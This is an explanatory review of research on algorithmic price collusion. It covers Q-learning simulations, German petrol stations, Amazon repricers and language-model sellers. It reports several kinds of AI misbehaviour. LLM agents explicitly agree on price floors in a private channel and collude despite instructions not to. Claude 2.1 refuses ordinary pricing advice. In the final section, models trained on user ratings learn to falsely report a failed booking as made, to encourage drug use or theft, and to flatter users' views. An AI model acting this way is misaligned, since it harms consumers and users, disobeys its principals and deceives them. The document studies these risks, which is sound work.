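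The collapse is evidence against the idea that a firm could train a program in private and release it ready to collude. It does not rule out punishment within the original pairs, since two people can enforce an arrangement that neither could carry over to a stranger.

These tests changed partners after training, whereas Arslan and colleagues changed them during training. They preregistered their main hypotheses and analysis. Four agents sold in the 2020 market, with 33 prices instead of 15. In half of the runs each agent kept the same partner throughout, and in the other half the researchers repeatedly reshuffled partners. They also varied whether agents could see their rival's prices and whether they could exchange short messages. Each agent included a small language model, but a Q-learning table effectively set the price.

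Keeping the same partner raised the average profit gain by 0.27 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35), and the effect was positive in all 20 comparisons between matched runs. The runs with hidden prices are the most informative, because an agent that can't learn of a price cut can't punish it. Prices in those runs still settled higher with a permanent partner, at 1.66 compared with 1.58, and by the end of training the difference in profit gain had grown to 0.52. With visible prices, the difference at the end was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not registered this split between hidden and visible prices in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

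These high prices were not stable in the economist's sense. For permanent partners with hidden prices, from 80 per cent of starting points, a sizeable price cut would have raised profit immediately and met no response. The agents also kept their high prices when the researchers paired them with a non-partner after training, since a policy that doesn't respond to the partner sets the same prices whoever the partner is. Profit gain dropped by only 0.02, against 0.33 when prices were visible. This is consistent with what Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn saw in sellers that remembered only their own price.

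Arslan and colleagues suggest that a permanent partner matters, even when sellers can't react to each other, because of a mechanism that Banchio and Mantegazza call spontaneous coupling. When one seller tries a high price, the other earns more at whatever price it is charging, so it raises its estimate of that price's value. If the same two sellers keep meeting, their estimates can rise together. The evidence is mixed. With only two agents, where reshuffling always returns the same partner, the effect vanished as expected. But about half of the researchers' predictions failed, and when prices were hidden, about half of the similarity between partners' tables also appeared between agents that had never met.

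### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that high prices can last without a reward-punishment strategy or a failure to optimise. The proof relies on regret, a property of learning rules.

Let pₜ be the learner's price in round t, qₜ its rival's price, and u the learner's profit. The learner's regret after T rounds is

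max over p of Σ u(p, qₜ) − Σ u(pₜ, qₜ),

the extra profit it would have made by charging the best single price throughout. A no-regret rule keeps this small relative to T, whatever the rival does. Swap regret is a more demanding measure:

max over π of Σ u(π(pₜ), qₜ) − Σ u(pₜ, qₜ),

where π replaces each price with some other price, or leaves it alone. Say a seller charged 5 in half the rounds and 8 in the other half. Ordinary regret compares its profit with charging 5 always, or 7 always, and so on. Swap regret also asks whether it should have charged 7 whenever it charged 8, with the other rounds unchanged. Other researchers had proposed no swap regret as a standard for competitive software, because when both sellers meet it, prices become competitive.

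Arunachaleswaran and colleagues examine a market where only one of two sellers, A, uses a no-swap-regret rule. The other, B, draws its price at random from a fixed distribution each round, regardless of what A does. Production costs nothing, the cheaper seller gets the whole market, and buyers will pay up to 1, so the monopoly price is 1 and the competitive price is close to 0.

Suppose B's price is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If A charges p, it undercuts B with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 0.5. The distribution of B's prices never changes, so A's rule must eventually lead it to charge about 0.5 nearly all the time. A then earns 0.25 per round. B sells in half the rounds at an average price of 0.25 and earns 0.125 per round. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, whereas competition would have brought the price close to zero.

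B can do better by setting the chance that its price exceeds p to c/p, for every p from c up to 1. A then earns p × c/p = c at any price in that range, and a tiny change to B's odds makes A prefer the top of the range. With A charging almost 1, B earns c ln(1/c), which is largest when c = 1/e, or about 0.37. Each seller then earns about 0.37, and buyers pay about 0.74. The researchers obtained the same figure numerically for grids of up to 200 prices, but their general proof guarantees only around 1 per cent of the monopoly price.

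Neither seller has a reason to change its program. Because A has no swap regret, B cannot do noticeably better than the best fixed distribution of prices, even with a policy that reacts to everything A does. And because B plays a fixed distribution, no program can do noticeably better against it than A's. B cannot be threatening A, since it never responds to A.

One can object that A responds to B. If B started undercutting A's high price in every round, A would learn to charge less, and B's restraint is profitable only because A would respond this way. This works as a deterrent, although A's program only looks for its own most profitable price. The result also depends on B using a different kind of program from A's. When both sellers use any of several common no-regret rules in this market, prices fall to the competitive level.

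In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) consider sellers that learn but ignore one another. Each seller uses its own past prices and noisy sales to estimate how demand depends on its price. Ignoring the rival can distort that estimate. If the rival tends to raise its price when the seller does, the seller loses few customers, concludes that its buyers are insensitive to price, and charges more.

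Prices then depend on how much the sellers experiment. If experimentation fades over time, as it does in most of these studies, prices can end up anywhere from nearly competitive to nearly collusive, depending on chance. If it doesn't fade, prices reach the competitive level, but the sellers permanently lose some revenue to experimenting. A seller that includes its rivals' prices in the estimate avoids this loss and earns strictly more than one that doesn't. Every seller therefore gains by switching, and once all have switched, prices are competitive. Wu and Zeevi conclude that ignoring rivals does not reliably lead to collusion.

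### Three causes of high prices

The experiments point to three causes, and different observations single them out.

| Cause | What keeps prices high | Observation that singles it out |
|---|---|---|
| Learned punishment | A price cut brings a response that costs more than the cut earned | No sequence of price cuts beats the rival's frozen policy, and prices fall when sellers cannot see past prices |
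| Learning failure | A seller has not found a more profitable price | A calculated best reply earns more, and prices fall when sellers explore more or learn better |
| Habits shared by a trained pair | Two policies have adapted to each other | Prices fall when sellers change partners, with the same program and settings |

The causes can overlap. Arslan and colleagues' agents with hidden prices charged high prices because they had one partner, but they also missed profitable cuts, so they combine a shared habit with a learning failure. The timing of a partner change also matters, since those agents kept their high prices if they met a new partner only after training. The best-reply test should be used together with the second observation, because Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' sellers would pass the test even though neither had learned to punish.

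The 2020 sellers show signs of all three. They lose most of their extra profit without memory, which is hard to explain unless their reactions to past prices help keep prices up. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a better reply available in all but one of their pairs, and most of the coordination disappeared when partners changed. Few of these sellers collude if collusion means high prices that a rival cannot profitably undercut by any plan, though most do if it is enough that the obvious price cut doesn't pay.

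## German petrol stations and other evidence from real markets

In a simulation, researchers can freeze one seller's policy and search for a better reply to it, but in real markets they often can't even find out which firms use pricing software, because firms rarely disclose it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found a way around this for German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the first study to measure how such software affects competition across an industry. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017, and German rules make their prices public, so both researchers and rivals' software can follow every price change.

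### How to spot the software

Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, explain its method in a summary with the same main title. Software should visibly change a station's pricing, so the researchers tracked four markers: how often the station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to competitors' price changes, and how strongly its prices reacted to crude oil shocks and to local weather. For each marker they looked for a structural break, meaning a week after which the marker behaves differently. The best candidate was the week with the highest F-statistic, which measures how much better a model with a break in that week fits the data than a model without one.

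A break in one marker could have many causes, such as a new manager, so the researchers counted a station as an adopter only if at least two markers broke within four weeks of each other. For example, a station would qualify if its price changes rose from four to nine a day and, within four weeks, the time it took to follow a neighbour fell from three hours to 20 minutes. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, and most breaks occurred in the summer of 2017, around the time the software came onto the market.

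A station may buy software for reasons that also affect its margin, so comparing adopters with other stations would be misleading. A well-run station, for instance, might have increased its margin anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore used an instrument, a variable that changes a station's chance of adopting but affects its margin only through adoption. Their instrument was adoption by the brand's headquarters. Brands had helped their stations adopt earlier technologies, such as electronic payment, and a decision made for a whole brand should depend little on conditions at any one station. Headquarters don't announce these decisions, so the researchers used the share of the brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy. The method would fail if brands introduced something else that raised margins at the same time, such as a new pricing policy.

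### Margins when one or both stations adopt

Adopting the software raised margins by roughly 15 per cent on average, but stations without a local competitor saw no increase. This counts against the innocent explanation that margins rose because the software predicts demand better, because better predictions should also benefit a station with no competitors.

In local markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software. Clark and Ershov put the increase at almost 40 per cent, compared with markets where no station had adopted it. A Marketing Science Institute (MSI, 2024) announcement of a later talk by Ershov gives 30 per cent. Both figures are large. The contrast with partial adoption is the study's best evidence that the software weakened competition. If the software only helped a station choose a better price against a given rival, a station that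 adopted it alone should also have gained.

The researchers also looked for signs of punishment. Once all stations in a market had adopted, a station was more likely to answer a competitor's price cut immediately with a cut of its own, but no more likely to answer a price rise. Clark and Ershov compare this to a punishment strategy or to price matching. Some of the effect is built into the method, since a faster response to competitors is one of the four markers that define an adopter, but that does not account for the difference between cuts and rises. However, a seller that considers only current profit also tends to answer a cut with a cut, as the forced price cuts in simulations showed, and the researchers could not run the best-reply test on petrol stations.

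### What was running at the stations?

Assad and colleagues observed prices but not the stations' software. Harrington (2024) reports that German stations widely adopted a product from a2i Systems, but Assad and colleagues could not tell whether neighbouring stations used the same product. If neighbouring stations did, the supplier may have shaped the prices of direct competitors.

It is also unclear whether the software learned to keep prices high. According to Clark and Ershov, vendors say that their programs train on past data, continue to learn from the results of their own prices, and mostly run without human intervention. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, describes petrol-pricing programs as neural networks that rely on prepared data sets instead of learning by interacting with the market. They are unlikely to be Q-learning tables that learned from scratch while setting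 real prices, since at one price an hour, the 850,000 rounds that the simulated sellers typically needed would take 97 years.

A much simpler program, with a one-line rule to match any price cut, could produce the same pattern. In the earlier two-seller pricing game, if one seller cuts its price and the rival's software matches the cut within minutes, the first seller earns 14 for those minutes and 6 afterwards, instead of a steady 10. Two stations with instant price matching would therefore have little reason to start a price war.

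Werner cites a survey of third-party pricing tools for online sellers in which 27 per cent of the tools were claimed to be self-learning, while 44 per cent used simpler methods such as fixed rules.

### A fast seller and a slow one

Simple rules can raise prices even when only one firm has good software. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices of over-the-counter drugs from five large online retailers. Some retailers had pricing technology that let them react to competitors faster than others. In a model fitted to this market, the algorithms raised markups noticeably, especially for the firms with better technology.

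The demand formula from the 2020 simulations, with its competitive price of about 1.47, shows how this can work. Suppose seller A can change its price only once a week, while seller B reprices every hour and always picks its most profitable reply. Because B responds almost immediately, A cannot win many customers by cutting its price. Knowing this, A does best to charge about 1.64, and B's best reply is about 1.55. Compared with the competitive outcome, A earns about 6 per cent more and B about 32 per cent more.

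Neither seller has threatened the other, and B's rule only maximises its short-term profit. A would cut its price to about 1.50 if B stayed at 1.55, but B would not stay there. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, treat such price increases as a distinct harm that can arise in competitive markets without collusion.

This mechanism doesn't fit the German result well. It predicts higher margins when only one of two neighbouring stations gets faster software, but Assad and colleagues found no increase in that case.

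### Repricers that raise the price again

On Amazon, sellers of the same product share one page, and most purchases go to a single featured offer, which is usually the cheapest. Many sellers let a repricing company set their prices. With a typical tool, the seller enters a minimum price, a maximum price and the amount by which to undercut the cheapest competitor. Musolff studied data from one of these companies in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*.

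Suppose two sellers both set a minimum of 10 and undercut each other by a cent at a time. They soon reach 10 and stay there. A "resetting" tool adds an instruction to jump to the maximum, say 20, after reaching the minimum. The competitor's tool still undercuts the cheapest rival by a cent, so it rises to 19.99 and the undercutting starts again. If prices fall at a steady pace, the average is about 15 instead of 10. The seller that resets loses some sales at the top of the cycle but regains them at much higher prices than before.

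Musolff found that repricing tools lowered prices at first. Sellers cut their prices by about 17 per cent when they started using one, and market prices fell by almost 10 per cent. But when a seller adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4 per cent. In one example, Amazon and an outside seller undercut each other on a running shoe and then raised their prices again, in a cycle that repeated about every 100 minutes. Prices varied by only ten cents over the cycle, and the outside seller's margin stayed around 35 per cent.

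According to Musolff's model, the average price over a cycle would equal the monopoly price, and cycles could become much more common if the available tools stay the same. Price cycles were still relatively rare in the data, even among products where at least one seller used a repricing tool.

People at the repricing companies devised the resetting rule to escape price wars, so no program had to discover it. The resulting sawtooth looks much like the one Klein's Q-learning sellers produced when they had 25 prices to choose from, so price data alone isn't enough to tell whether a person wrote the strategy or an agent learned it.

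Sellers on these platforms also automate their advertising. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, note that concerns about collusion come mainly from studies of price alone, and they examine agents that choose prices and advertising together. If agents learned to keep their advertising bids low, sellers' costs would fall, and coordination might lower prices rather than raise them.

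### Project Nessie

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that a secret Amazon algorithm called "Project Nessie" identified products for which it predicted that other online stores would follow Amazon's price increases. The journalist David Shepardson reported that, according to the FTC, the algorithm raised what US households paid by more than a billion dollars. Amazon's general defence is that the FTC has confused "common retail practices" with anticompetitive conduct.

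If the allegation is true, people chose the strategy, and the software only helped find the products on which it would work. Competing stores needed no plan of their own, because a store that automatically matched Amazon's prices would have raised its own without anyone there knowing why Amazon's had risen.

The case has not yet come to trial. In March 2025 a federal judge permanently dismissed related state-law claims by New Jersey and Pennsylvania. According to Law360's case history, *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc*, the judge found nothing "unconscionable" about the project and nothing deceptive about its concealment. The FTC's own suit continues, but much of it concerns the penalties Amazon allegedly imposes on sellers who charge less elsewhere, rather than the project. Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, reported on 30 November that both sides had filed their final pretrial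 answers and that a trial before a judge in Seattle was set for 29 March 2027. The trial may be delayed. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reported that in October the parties were arguing over whether delays in a California case against Amazon should push the date back.

### People and trained algorithms in the same market

None of this field evidence shows whether software colludes more than people would in the same position. Werner tested this in an online experiment with 313 participants. Some of them only received the profits of an algorithm, so that people playing against the algorithm still affected another person's earnings.

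In each round, 60 simulated buyers each bought one unit from the cheapest seller, paying at most 4. Sellers had no costs and chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. The competitive price was 1 and the monopoly price 4. After every round the game continued with a probability of 95 per cent, which acts as a discount factor of 0.95. Werner trained Q-learning sellers against each other in simulations and selected a policy that was profitable, hard to exploit and able to recover from price cuts. This policy then played against people without further learning.

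The policy charged 4 if everyone had charged 4 or everyone had charged 1 in the last round, and otherwise charged 1. Game theorists call this win-stay, lose-shift. With two sellers, a person who cooperates at 4 earns 120 per round. Undercutting at 3 earns 180, but in the next round both sellers charge 1 and the person earns 30. Alternating between the two averages 105, so cooperation pays better. With three sellers, cooperation earns each of them 80, but a person facing two copies of the policy can alternate between 180 and 20 and average 100, so alternating pays better. Werner estimates that 29 per cent of people exploited the policy in this way in each type of market. The share who always cooperated was 61 per cent against one algorithm and 48 per cent against two.

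The table gives average market prices over all three games that each participant played. Markets with only algorithms come from simulations.

| Algorithms in the market | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| One | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| Two | 3.97 | 2.48 |
| Three | – | 2.26 |

With two sellers, replacing one person with an algorithm had no statistically detectable effect on prices, but replacing both brought prices almost to the monopoly level. This matches the German finding that margins rose only when both stations adopted algorithmic pricing.

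Having one algorithm among three sellers seems to have lowered prices, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.07). The two people had to coordinate with each other as well as with the program, and most failed. Markets of three algorithms had higher prices than markets of inexperienced people. But people's prices rose with practice, from an average of 1.57 in the first game to 2.40 in the third, by which time the difference had disappeared.

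The figure of 3.97 depends on very long training. At the chosen settings, a seller still picks a random price 37 per cent of the time after 100 million rounds, which would take over 11,000 years at one price an hour. Werner accepts that firms would have to train such sellers in simulations, and a simulation is only useful if it resembles the real market.

Sellers trained privately may also meet new partners, and in richer markets the simulated sellers mostly stopped colluding when they faced sellers they had not trained with. Werner's two-seller market is an exception. The 100 best-scoring policies there all followed the same win-stay, lose-shift rule, and two copies of that rule return to the monopoly price within two rounds whether or not they trained together. Having only six prices probably contributed a lot to this result. Across all training settings, only 5 per cent of two-seller runs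 produced exactly this rule. With three sellers, 26 of the 100 best policies followed it, and many of the others depended on the habits of their training partners.

Firms also have to decide whether to use an algorithm, which Werner's participants could not. The laboratory experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) gave participants this choice. Prices were higher at first among those who could hand over their pricing, but they fell in later games as people overrode the algorithm or undercut the prices it set, and fewer people kept using it. The experiment produced only limited evidence that algorithms promote collusion under these conditions. Petrol stations may differ if, as the vendors say, most of them leave the software to run by itself.

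## Language models setting prices against each other

A shop owner can now hand over pricing without needing a program that has practised for millions of rounds. A general-purpose language model will name a price in reply to a written request, called a prompt, because its maker has already trained it on vast amounts of text and then on following instructions. This avoids the objection that learning takes too long to be useful to a firm.

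A language model also adapts differently from a Q-learning seller. In the experiments below, the researchers don't retrain the model during the game, so its profits don't change its weights. Each round, the model receives a new prompt containing the recent market history, and any adaptation happens through that text. Most designs also let the model write notes to itself for the next round. A note can contain a plan, such as "match the rival if it drops below 2.00", whereas a Q-learning seller has only a table of numbers. Because of its training text, a model may also avoid a price war without having been through one.

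### GPT-4 in the 2020 market

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two language-model sellers into the market from the 2020 Q-learning experiment, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. They ran the main experiment in December 2023 and January 2024 and last revised the paper in August 2026.

The researchers first gave five models the easier job of pricing as a monopolist. OpenAI's GPT-4 found the best price in all three runs. The other four, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, never found it, and Claude 2.1 ended two runs early by refusing to give pricing advice that might "take advantage of consumers". The researchers therefore used GPT-4 for the two-seller game.

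The game lasted 300 rounds. Each prompt gave the seller's cost, a price ceiling, and a table of the last 100 rounds with both sellers' prices and the seller's own sales and profit. It omitted the demand formula and the fact that the rival was a computer program. GPT-4 had to explain its reasoning, update its notes (one file of plans and one of insights), and set a price. In another test with a single seller, all 12 runs reached the monopoly price when GPT-4 kept its notes, but only 6 of 12 did when the researchers wiped them after every round.

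Two versions of the prompt made long-run profit the "TOP PRIORITY". The first added that the seller should not undermine profitability. The second added that pricing below a competitor usually sells more product, and it allowed risky or aggressive experiments. Neither mentioned cooperation or retaliation.

Both versions led to prices above the competitive level in 21 runs each. With the second version, sellers charged 1.69 on average over the last 50 rounds, and their profit gain was about 0.55. The first version led to higher prices and profits close to the monopoly level. Some pairs priced above the monopoly level and lost sales as a result.

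### What a change of wording does

GPT-4 sellers given the first prompt consistently answered yes when the researchers asked whether a lower price usually sells more. Stating this fact in the instructions, as the second prompt does, still lowered prices.

The same thing happened when Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 bid in auctions. Two bidders valued an item equally, and the winner paid its own bid. Bidders made an average profit of 11.5 per cent of the item's value when told in the prompt that lower bids mean lower payments, but only 0.6 per cent when told that higher bids win more often.

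An instruction to give the future less weight had no such effect. Fish and colleagues rewrote the second prompt to say that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. Over 12 runs the average price was 1.685, practically the same as before, and the sellers' plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future at all made the model focus on it. The rewritten prompt still asked for profits "over many periods", whereas a discount factor of 0 gives the future no weight. This may explain why pairs with a discount factor of 0 priced competitively in the study by Keppo and colleagues.

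Telling models not to collude has had mixed results. When Keppo and colleagues told pairs of GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost and far below the competitive price. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), sellers running DeepSeek-R1 tended to collude even when the prompt told them not to. Firms also can't rely on a model's assurance that its pricing help won't lead to collusion, which GPT-4 gave when asked in October 2024.

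### Do the models avoid price wars?

Fish and colleagues split the plans from the 42 runs into about 88,000 sentences. Only 239 mention a price war, and 221 of those are closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, the researchers rewound the runs to points between rounds 2 and 13. They deleted the seller's notes, inserted one sentence warning against price wars, and asked the model for a price again.

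Across 3,024 of these tests, the new price was on average 0.039 higher than the original. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The researchers deleted the old notes in both cases, so deletion alone cannot explain the opposite effects, and what a seller writes in its notes does influence its price.

The influence is modest, though. A rise of 0.039 is less than a tenth of the distance from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and the tests cover only the opening rounds. The warning also had less effect with the first prompt (0.020) than with the second (0.058). Fish and colleagues take this as a sign that the first prompt already inclines GPT-4 to avoid price wars, even when this isn't written in the notes. That is plausible, but sellers that already charge more may also have less room to raise their prices.

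It is less clear whether a price cut would start a price war. With the first prompt, when the rival's price was 0.10 lower in one round, the seller's next price was about 0.01 lower. With the second prompt, the response was a fifth as large. Fish and colleagues say this pattern is consistent with a reward-punishment strategy. But by the demand formula, a seller that cared only about current profit would lower its price by about 0.04 in response to the same cut. These sellers therefore reacted less than ordinary competition would require, at least in normal play. A forced price cut, like the one in the 2020 experiment, would be a better test.

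### Newer models

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the GPT-4 experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first prompt. Prices averaged 1.79, still well above the competitive level, but the average profit gain was only about 0.43. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine models. All three proprietary models, including GPT-5, kept prices above the competitive level with two sellers and with three.

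Language models can also keep prices high when price competition is stronger. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market where two sellers offer identical goods and every customer buys from the cheaper one. Most standard learning programs end up pricing near cost in this market, though often only after hundreds of thousands of rounds. Language models that saw the full price history and set a price every round kept prices so high that buyers got only 15 per cent of the total gains from trade.

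### With a private channel and without one

The sellers described so far could not talk to each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) put three to eight agents into a pricing game in which all paid the same wholesale price and each was to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

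When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. The evidence for that is thinner, because sellers with identical costs can also arrive at the same price by competing, and the account doesn't report how far above cost the matched prices were. The agreement in the private channel needs no such interpretation. It is explicit collusion, and nobody had asked for it. (Models have also used messages to collude in simulated shop businesses.)

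Anthropic argues that competition can disappear because copies of one model tend to act alike in the same situation. If so, a market in which firms use different models should be safer.

### Four sellers, four models

Lee tested this in September 2026 with four sellers in the 2020 market (*Who Leads and Who Collects*). Having four sellers lowers the competitive price to 1.33 and raises the monopoly price to 2.05. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model, each the cheapest its maker offered, with reasoning set to the minimum. Lee used a shortened version of Fish and colleagues' first prompt, 20 rounds of history and two short notes. Each of the eleven line-ups (four copies of one model, two copies each of two models, or one copy of all four) played 20 runs of 200 rounds. The table covers the last 50 rounds of each run.

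| Sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
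| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Claude and Gemini sustained high prices on their own, but DeepSeek did so in only some runs. GPT's figure is negative because in 14 of the 20 runs its prices drifted far above the monopoly level, where so many buyers left that the sellers earned less than they would have by competing.

In every run, each Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and each Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models almost stopped reacting and prices stayed where they were. That level was usually higher when Gemini was present. In four of the all-Gemini runs, the price stuck at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit, while the sellers described a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes.

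The leader did not profit most. When two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, and those six cents gave DeepSeek a profit gain of 0.87 against Gemini's 0.59. Across the six pairings DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. (With one of each in the market, Claude came out slightly ahead of DeepSeek.)

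After round 30, Gemini sellers that had just been undercut lowered their own prices in the next round only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude sellers 18 per cent. Lee calculates that a seller cutting its price from the monopoly level to 1.50 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 for as long as the others kept their prices unchanged. These high prices therefore look more like a failure to learn than the result of punishment, though the models might respond more strongly to a cut that deep.

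The ranking applies to four cheap models and one prompt. It does not rank the companies that make them, since OpenAI's GPT-5 nano never settled while its GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 held prices up in the other studies.

### Does variety protect competition?

Keppo and colleagues argue that differences between sellers can weaken collusion. When two patient sellers ran the same DeepSeek model, their prices ended 22 per cent above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10 per cent when one seller was impatient, and to 7 per cent when one couldn't see its rival's past prices. Against a Q-learning seller, it was 2 per cent if the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8 per cent if it was still learning. Only a difference in model size left prices high, at 21 per cent, with the smaller model coming to follow the larger one's steady price.

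Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the low prices may come from pairing the Q-learning seller with a new partner rather than from mixing algorithms. That seller had trained against another Q-learner, and such sellers mostly stop colluding with any new partner, even one that runs the same program.

The check with GPT-5-mini supports the opposite conclusion. Two patient sellers charged 2.31 on average, while a patient and an impatient seller averaged 2.00. Keppo and colleagues count the lower price as weaker collusion, but both prices are above the monopoly price of 1.92. By the demand formula, two sellers at 2.00 earn almost the full monopoly profit and two at 2.31 earn much less, so the mixed pair came closer to what a cartel would want.

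Keppo and colleagues also report that adding sellers breaks up collusion, with prices 36 per cent above the competitive level for three sellers, 11 per cent for four and 3 per cent for five. They compare all three prices with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as sellers enter. The table shows the gaps recalculated with the same demand formula.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price for that number | Gap |
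|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price for a market of three. Five sellers never settled on a price, but after 1,000 rounds they were still charging well above the competitive price.

In Lee's experiment, mixed markets as a group had a profit gain of 0.31, compared with 0.40 for single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding Gemini to a DeepSeek market tripled the profit gain. The best evidence that mixing models lowers the profit gain comes from the market with one of each model, where half of the runs ended near the competitive outcome. But after Lee corrects for the number of comparisons, that market's difference from the single-model average is significant in only one of two statistical tests. None of the changes in the two-model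 markets is significant in Lee's main test after the same correction.

Differences in set-up can also have either effect. When Fish and colleagues gave one GPT-4 seller the first prompt and the other the second, both still charged supracompetitive prices, and the seller with the second prompt undercut its rival and earned more. Bichler and colleagues paired a seller that named one price with a seller that assigned probabilities to several prices and worked from summarised data. When each could see the other's prices, their joint profit reached 98 per cent of the monopoly level. When three sellers used a mix of these set-ups, prices ended at or near the competitive level. Each of these last results comes from a single run.

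A mix of different models is therefore poor protection against high prices by itself. A different model may undercut the others until prices collapse, or it may set a high price that the others settle below. A regulator who knows only that the models differ can't tell which to expect.

### Are the models repeating a textbook?

A sceptic could say that these sellers discover nothing, because a prompt that asks for long-run profit in a small, closed market resembles a familiar exercise and the model reproduces the familiar answer. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* lists a similar objection, that such prompts induce repeated-game reasoning that would not carry over to real markets with new competitors and incomplete information. It replies that real markets also have features that help collusion, such as stable competitors and predictable demand.

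In Lee's experiment, Gemini and Claude sellers used "cooperate" or "coordinate" in their notes in about half of all rounds, and DeepSeek sellers mentioned price wars in 53 per cent. The sellers in Keppo and colleagues' study also responded to the stated discount factor in the direction theory predicts.

But a model that simply applied the textbook would not keep its price at 3.00 and earn less than half the competitive profit, since no theory of collusion recommends a price that leaves every seller worse off than competition. There is also more than one textbook answer, because the one-round equilibrium is at least as standard as the cartel. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that models in a quantity-setting market tended to cooperate instead of settling at that equilibrium when the prompt covered several rounds.

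The prices that sellers reach depend heavily on the information they are given. Bichler and colleagues varied this information in the 2020 market and measured prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price. Sellers that saw the full history and the rival's prices ended around 1. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the figure, and so did replacing the history with a summary. Sellers with both changes, which also assigned probabilities to prices and revised them only every 50 rounds, ended at 0.13. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because each version had only five runs and the results varied widely. The training data contained the same textbooks throughout, so the textbooks alone can't explain the differences. But a model may need to see its rival's prices to apply the textbook strategy, so this result doesn't refute the sceptic on its own.

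A single run against a very simple opponent is harder to explain as recitation, because the language model adapted to that particular rival within a few rounds. The opponent raised its price by one step after every round with a sale and lowered it by one step after every round without one. From the third round on, the model charged the same price as the opponent. They split the customers, so the opponent made a sale every round and kept raising its price. By round 21, both had reached the highest price allowed.

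The most likely explanation is that training gives the model a disposition and a vocabulary, and the prompt and market data determine how it uses them as a seller. Nobody can yet say which part of the training text is responsible, because the problem of tracing a model's output back to particular documents remains unsolved. Fish and colleagues point out that papers and court documents about algorithmic collusion also become training text, and may make later models more inclined to collude.

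## Language models rewarded for sales, votes and approval

The profits that language models earned in the pricing games did not change their weights. But a company can retrain a model on people's reactions to it, which makes any reply that wins approval more likely, whether or not it is honest. Researchers can test the effect of this reward by comparing the same model before and after training.

### Training on thumbs-up ratings

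In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on ratings from users simulated by language models. The model had already been through safety training, and before the new training it behaved well in nearly all of the test conversations.

In each round of training, the model talked to many users, who rated the conversations. The researchers kept the best-rated conversations as good examples and the worst-rated as bad ones, and adjusted the model to make replies like the good examples more likely. The next round used the adjusted model. Nobody showed the model how to lie or manipulate, so it could discover these behaviors only through random variation in its own answers.

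In one set of conversations, the user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the error. Within a few training cycles, the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, talk them out of the trip, or carry on as if it had never tried to book. In other conversations, it learned to encourage users who were tempted by drugs or theft, to leave out the risks when users were undecided, and to agree with users' political views, however extreme. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, changed in the same way.

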